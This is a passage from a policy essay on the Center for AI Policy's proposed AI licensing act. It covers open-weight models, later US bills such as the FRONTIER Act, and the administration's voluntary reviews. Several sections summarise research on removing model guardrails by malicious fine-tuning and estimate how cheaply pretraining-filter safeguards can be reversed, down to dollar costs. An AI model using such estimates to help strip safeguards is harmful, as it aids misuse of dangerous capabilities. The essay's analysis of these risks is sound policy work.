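CAIP set out a more practical standard for open models in July 2024, when it criticised Meta's release of Llama 3.1. Meta had voluntarily tested whether the model would increase catastrophic risks, but as far as CAIP could tell, it had tested only the version it had fine-tuned to be safe. CAIP called this a closed-source safety test on an open-source system. Researchers had already removed the guardrails on Llama 2 for $200, and CAIP saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help develop biological weapons if someone removed its guardrails too.

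The criticism is sound, and it has since become close to standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model means analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reported that the adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

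An open-weight model can pass this test. If people cannot make a model dangerous by retraining it, the developer's inability to recall it matters much less. Under section 8(j), however, a model that stayed harmless after retraining would still have lost points because nobody could trace it or shut it down. CAIP's own criticism of Meta therefore suggests a better rule, which section 8(k) allowed the Administration to adopt but did not require.

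### Safeguards that survive retraining

The critics also assumed that a developer cannot prevent harmful changes to published weights. This was largely true of the methods common in 2024, when developers trained a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or tried to erase particular knowledge from it. Attackers could undo either with a few hundred steps of retraining. Researchers have since had more success by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

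O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Stella Biderman, who had attacked CAIP's proposals in 2023, was on the team. The strict version of their filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about knowledge relevant to bioweapons, falling to chance level when they could not compare the possible answers, but showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore this knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training had achieved.

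The result is less reassuring given how little the attack would cost. By the standard estimate, the attack takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who had a suitable dataset and knew how to fine-tune a model.

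Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more. At 3 billion parameters, it cut the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, with almost no loss on other proteins. But retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

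Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents, as earlier work did. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Token-level filtering also withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than a leading technique for erasing knowledge after training.

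All these models are small by the Act's standards, and larger ones cost more to retrain. Applying the attack from *Deep Ignorance* to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost roughly $2,000 at 40% of an H100's peak speed and $4 an hour. A larger model might need more data to recover, as Maiwald and colleagues found on one of their measures. Even ten times as much data would raise the cost to only about $20,000, which could deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

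Attackers may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses, but hacking relies on ordinary programming skill, which is hard to remove without ruining the model for everyone else. Hacking is also a pressing concern. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

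Filtering therefore weakens the claim that developers of open models can't prevent harmful modification, but does not refute it. It doesn't help them trace users, limit access or shut a model down. It would have helped an applicant under the Act mainly on other factors, since a model that knows little about pathogens is less dangerous to begin with. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for these models as limited.

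### Release to vetted users

A developer could have met more of the Act's factors by releasing weights only to selected people. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that openness increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open to everyone, while models above a risk threshold would go only to credentialed researchers through verified downloads, the way medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive data. Other researchers could run a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without getting the weights.

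Releasing weights only to a limited group of recipients fits the Act well. The developer would know who had the weights, those people could hold permits, and the deployment permit already applied to a specified set of users. This may be the kind of partly open release that Mowshowitz saw in section 8(k). But it would not have satisfied people who want weights that anyone can download, and it depends on every recipient keeping them secure. Meta limited the first Llama's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within two weeks someone had posted them online.

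## The bill's reception in Washington and what followed

CAIP launched the Act on 9 April 2024 with no sponsor in Congress. Politico Pro reported that the group had registered its first lobbyist only the previous December. Green-Lowe told the outlet that CAIP had already held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the bill and four briefings for congressional staff.

Safety advocates disagreed about the launch. One worried that promoting the bill without any supporters would make the field look bad and narrow the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians will consider. The same advocate called the launch an act of high integrity. Mowshowitz thought it had made this kind of law more likely because people now had specific provisions to argue over. Chilson wrote that the proposal should "SLAM the Overton window shut".

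Four senators proposed licences for frontier AI the same month, so CAIP's bill had not stopped Congress from considering strict regulation. But there is little sign that it made Congress more willing to do so. A year later, Green-Lowe wrote that any binding requirement on American developers was still at the very edge of what Congress would discuss.

### Prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz replied that analysts at Cato and Reason raise this alarm about so many bills that it carries little information. That may be a fair complaint about the analysts, but it doesn't address Duffield's argument.

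The constitutional objection is weak against the permits for hardware and training, which govern what a company does with its own machines. It is much stronger against a permit to publish weights, because the government would be licensing publication itself. The objection therefore applies most to open releases, which already had the least chance of approval.

American courts have ruled on similar questions about software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was expression and struck down the export licensing rules for it, partly because they gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program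 did rather than any idea it conveyed. A government lawyer defending the Act would have relied on *Corley*.

Legal scholars disagree about whether AI models get even that much protection. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is communicating when a model generates text, so safety laws need not meet the strictest constitutional tests. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), are inclined to protect the output, mainly because users have rights to listen and to speak. Weights are a harder case than output or source code. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Alan Rozenshtein concluded in Lawfare in April 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights.

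If a court had treated weights as speech, the Act's permit system would have been hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing body to decide quickly and to bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Under the Act, the 60-day deadline was not firm, the developer had to prove that a model was safe, and officials could score the applicant's reputation. Duffield's "abjectly" is too confident for an unsettled area of law. Still, the Act would have been safer in court with fixed requirements, which Mowshowitz wanted for other reasons.

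### Emergency powers

Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed about how long the government could have shut down the industry. Chilson wrote in Reason that the Administrator could halt all frontier AI for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe replied in his letter that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. According to Mowshowitz's summary of section 16, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and extending it would take an act of Congress.

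All three figures are consistent if the Act provided for two stages. The Administrator could first have issued an order lasting up to six months, which would have ended after two unless the president approved it. A presidential declaration would then have allowed a longer emergency and wider powers. On this reading, Chilson gave the maximum length of the Administrator's order without mentioning the need for approval, while Green-Lowe mentioned the approval but left out the president's larger emergency power.

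Green-Lowe disputed only how long an emergency could last, not what officials could do during it. According to Mowshowitz, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, limited access to hardware and imposed a general moratorium during a declared emergency. A final clause would have allowed any other action consistent with the Act that the Administrator thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Chilson adds that the Administrator could have destroyed hardware and software, posted guards to remove people from buildings, and called on the FBI and federal marshals.

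Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency but saw no alternative. He thought a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster would stop it with or without a statute, and that it was better to have one. Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that the emergency powers were for crises lasting days or weeks, because some disasters would unfold too fast for any government to respond and others slowly enough for Congress to legislate. He thought officials with no plan for such a crisis might do too little because they were unsure of their authority, or too much, for instance by nationalising all advanced AI over a marginal threat.

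This is a good argument for deciding in advance what the government may do in an emergency, but not for the catch-all clause, which would have left officials to work out the limits of their authority during the crisis. The powers would also have been of little use against a dangerous open-weight model already in circulation.

### Rejected rules and the severability clause

Chilson objected most to section 6, on rulemaking, and he persuaded Mowshowitz about one clause, which concerned the Congressional Review Act. Under that act, Congress can cancel a new regulation, and the agency may not then issue another that is "substantially the same". Under CAIP's bill, a regulation would not count as the same if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20%.

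If the Administration had required permits from 10^25 FLOP and Congress had cancelled the rule, the Administrator could have reissued it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25, or even 8 × 10^24, which is stricter than the version Congress rejected. Since the thresholds for Tiers 2 and 3 were a factor of 100 apart, a 20% change in compute would have made almost no practical difference. Mowshowitz called the clause "shenanigans" and wanted it removed. He suggested instead requiring agencies to tell Congress when a new rule resembled a rejected one, so that Congress could send it back.

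A clause in the bill let urgent rules take effect without the usual waiting period but expressly preserved Congress's power to cancel them. Chilson's claim in Reason that the bill tried to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act is therefore overstated.

Section 6 also addressed the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court refuses to read a vague grant of power as covering decisions of great national importance. The bill stated that Congress intended to give the agency broad authority over the major security risks of advanced AI. Mowshowitz found the wording uncomfortable, but he did not believe Congress could keep up with AI by passing a new law for each development.

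The severability clause, which set out what courts should do with the rest of the Act if they found part of it unconstitutional, drew a sharper attack. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy analyst, said it came close to declaring AI too scary for the Constitution to apply. According to the clause, even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It required courts to keep the rest of the Act in force unless that would be counterproductive for security. It also called for them to amend an invalid provision rather than strike it out, so that the provision reduced major security risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution".

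Mittelsteadt's charge fails because those last words make the Constitution the limit. Mowshowitz went further and called the clause good law, since it would let courts carry out what Congress intended. He acknowledged that American judges normally can't do this. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that it will not rewrite a statute to make it constitutional, so judges would probably have ignored the request and struck down the invalid provision as usual.

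The acquaintance who read the bill for Mowshowitz had wanted an existing agency to run the scheme. Members of Congress who later wrote their own bills chose existing departments, mainly Commerce and Energy.

### Smaller requests and a revised bill

Within four months of the launch, CAIP was asking Congress for much less. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), published on 24 July, contained three short proposals: stronger cybersecurity standards for AI, emergency planning for AI threats, and protection for whistleblowers. None of them required permits or restricted open weights. CAIP explained that the election and a shortened congressional calendar made major legislation difficult.

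CAIP also backed bills that the industry supported. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists CAIP, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the endorsers of a bill to set up a federal centre for AI research and evaluation. The committee approved the bill in September 2024, but it did not become law.

In April 2025 CAIP published a revision, the Responsible AI Act (RAIA), which Green-Lowe described as more Republican-friendly because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The revision still included permits, and the federal office that reviewed the audits, now called the Frontier AI Administration, could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

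The announcement did not mention open weights, but the revision would have greatly changed how the bill treated them. According to the Center for AI Policy, the revision exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. At $4 an hour for an H100 chip, training gpt-oss-120b cost about $8 million and Llama 3.1 roughly $100 million. If the $1 billion limit applied to each model separately, developers could have published both without a permit. If it applied to a developer's total spending on training, it would have exempted small laboratories but probably not Meta or OpenAI.

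Whether a developer above the limit could release an open model would have depended on which safeguards auditors considered adequate. Auditors could reasonably have approved an open model that stayed harmless after hostile retraining, but if they expected the developer to be able to withdraw the model, they could not have approved any open release. After the revision, the argument that the bill effectively banned open models therefore no longer applied to most of them, but it remained unsettled for the largest.

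Two other changes would have helped open developers and small users. The 2025 version allowed private suits only by groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damages, so hospitals that lost $40 million to a retrained open model could no longer have sued its publisher. The federal government could still have sued over major security risks. The hardware rules no longer covered people who bought or gave away a single chip, and only wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to report.

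### The end of CAIP

The group did not last long enough to promote the new version. Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, had about $150,000 left, and would have to lay off its ten staff at the end of the month unless donors gave more. In 2024 some donors had given six-figure sums after a half-hour call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half as funders repeatedly turned it down. Some funders told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. People familiar with the decisions also blamed CAIP's own mistakes, particularly hiring too quickly.

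CAIP then closed for lack of money, as Kraus wrote in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*. Kraus left open the possibility that new donations would revive CAIP, but they did not.

Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years and said that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. He did not name the offices, citing Washington etiquette, and none of the three bills passed. This is some evidence that congressional staff took CAIP seriously, but not that the Act influenced any later proposal. Later bills share features with CAIP's, such as outside audits and a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Biden's executive order had used that threshold before CAIP did, and many other groups favoured audits.

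### Later bills in Congress

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a two-page framework for licensing frontier models. Developers would have needed a licence before releasing a model, and the licence's tier would have determined how widely they could share it. A developer could get a licence to release a low-risk model as open source, but might be allowed to offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. The framework was clearer than the instruction in CAIP's Act to consider open models fairly, because it explicitly allowed some frontier models to be published.

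In December the senators turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. CAIP endorsed it, though Green-Lowe noted that it dealt only with misuse involving weapons of mass destruction and not with AI that escapes human control. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

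Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had outlined a licensing plan in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they submitted to a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over information. The bill had no exemption for open weights, so publishing them would count as deployment. A developer that cooperated could still publish an open model, because release did not depend on a passing score.

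Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill does not require permission, but a developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time of release. The largest companies would also have to hire licensed private verifiers to assess their safeguards continuously.

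The bill would still let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas CAIP's Act placed that burden on the developer.

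The FRONTIER Act treats open release as a reason for further scrutiny but not for blocking it. Its examples of changes that can call for a new risk assessment include releasing a model's weights, so a company that had sold access to a model might need to publish a second report before letting people download it. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only nonpublic weights. The bill does not require developers to trace people who download a model or to shut down copies.

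Many capable open models, including Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b, would not be subject even to these duties because they fall far below the bill's compute threshold, which officials could raise but not lower. The bill has no equivalent of the benchmark trigger in CAIP's Act.

Congress had passed neither bill by the start of October 2026. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

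### The administration's voluntary reviews

President Trump ordered a system of voluntary government reviews for frontier models in June 2026. Officials showed the resulting framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Participating developers would give the government a model for 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They would not need the government's permission to proceed with the release.

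The framework covers only closed models and, by its own terms, does not restrict open models after their release. The administration thus excluded the models that CAIP's Act would have controlled most tightly. A voluntary scheme would have had little effect on many of them anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

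Some smaller laboratories that build open models feared that excluding these models from the reviews would lead customers to prefer closed models with apparent government approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The exclusion may also be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

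In September the White House was still working out with companies how the reviews would operate. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a further accord with Trump on frontier model safety, which Lau and colleagues also classify as voluntary.
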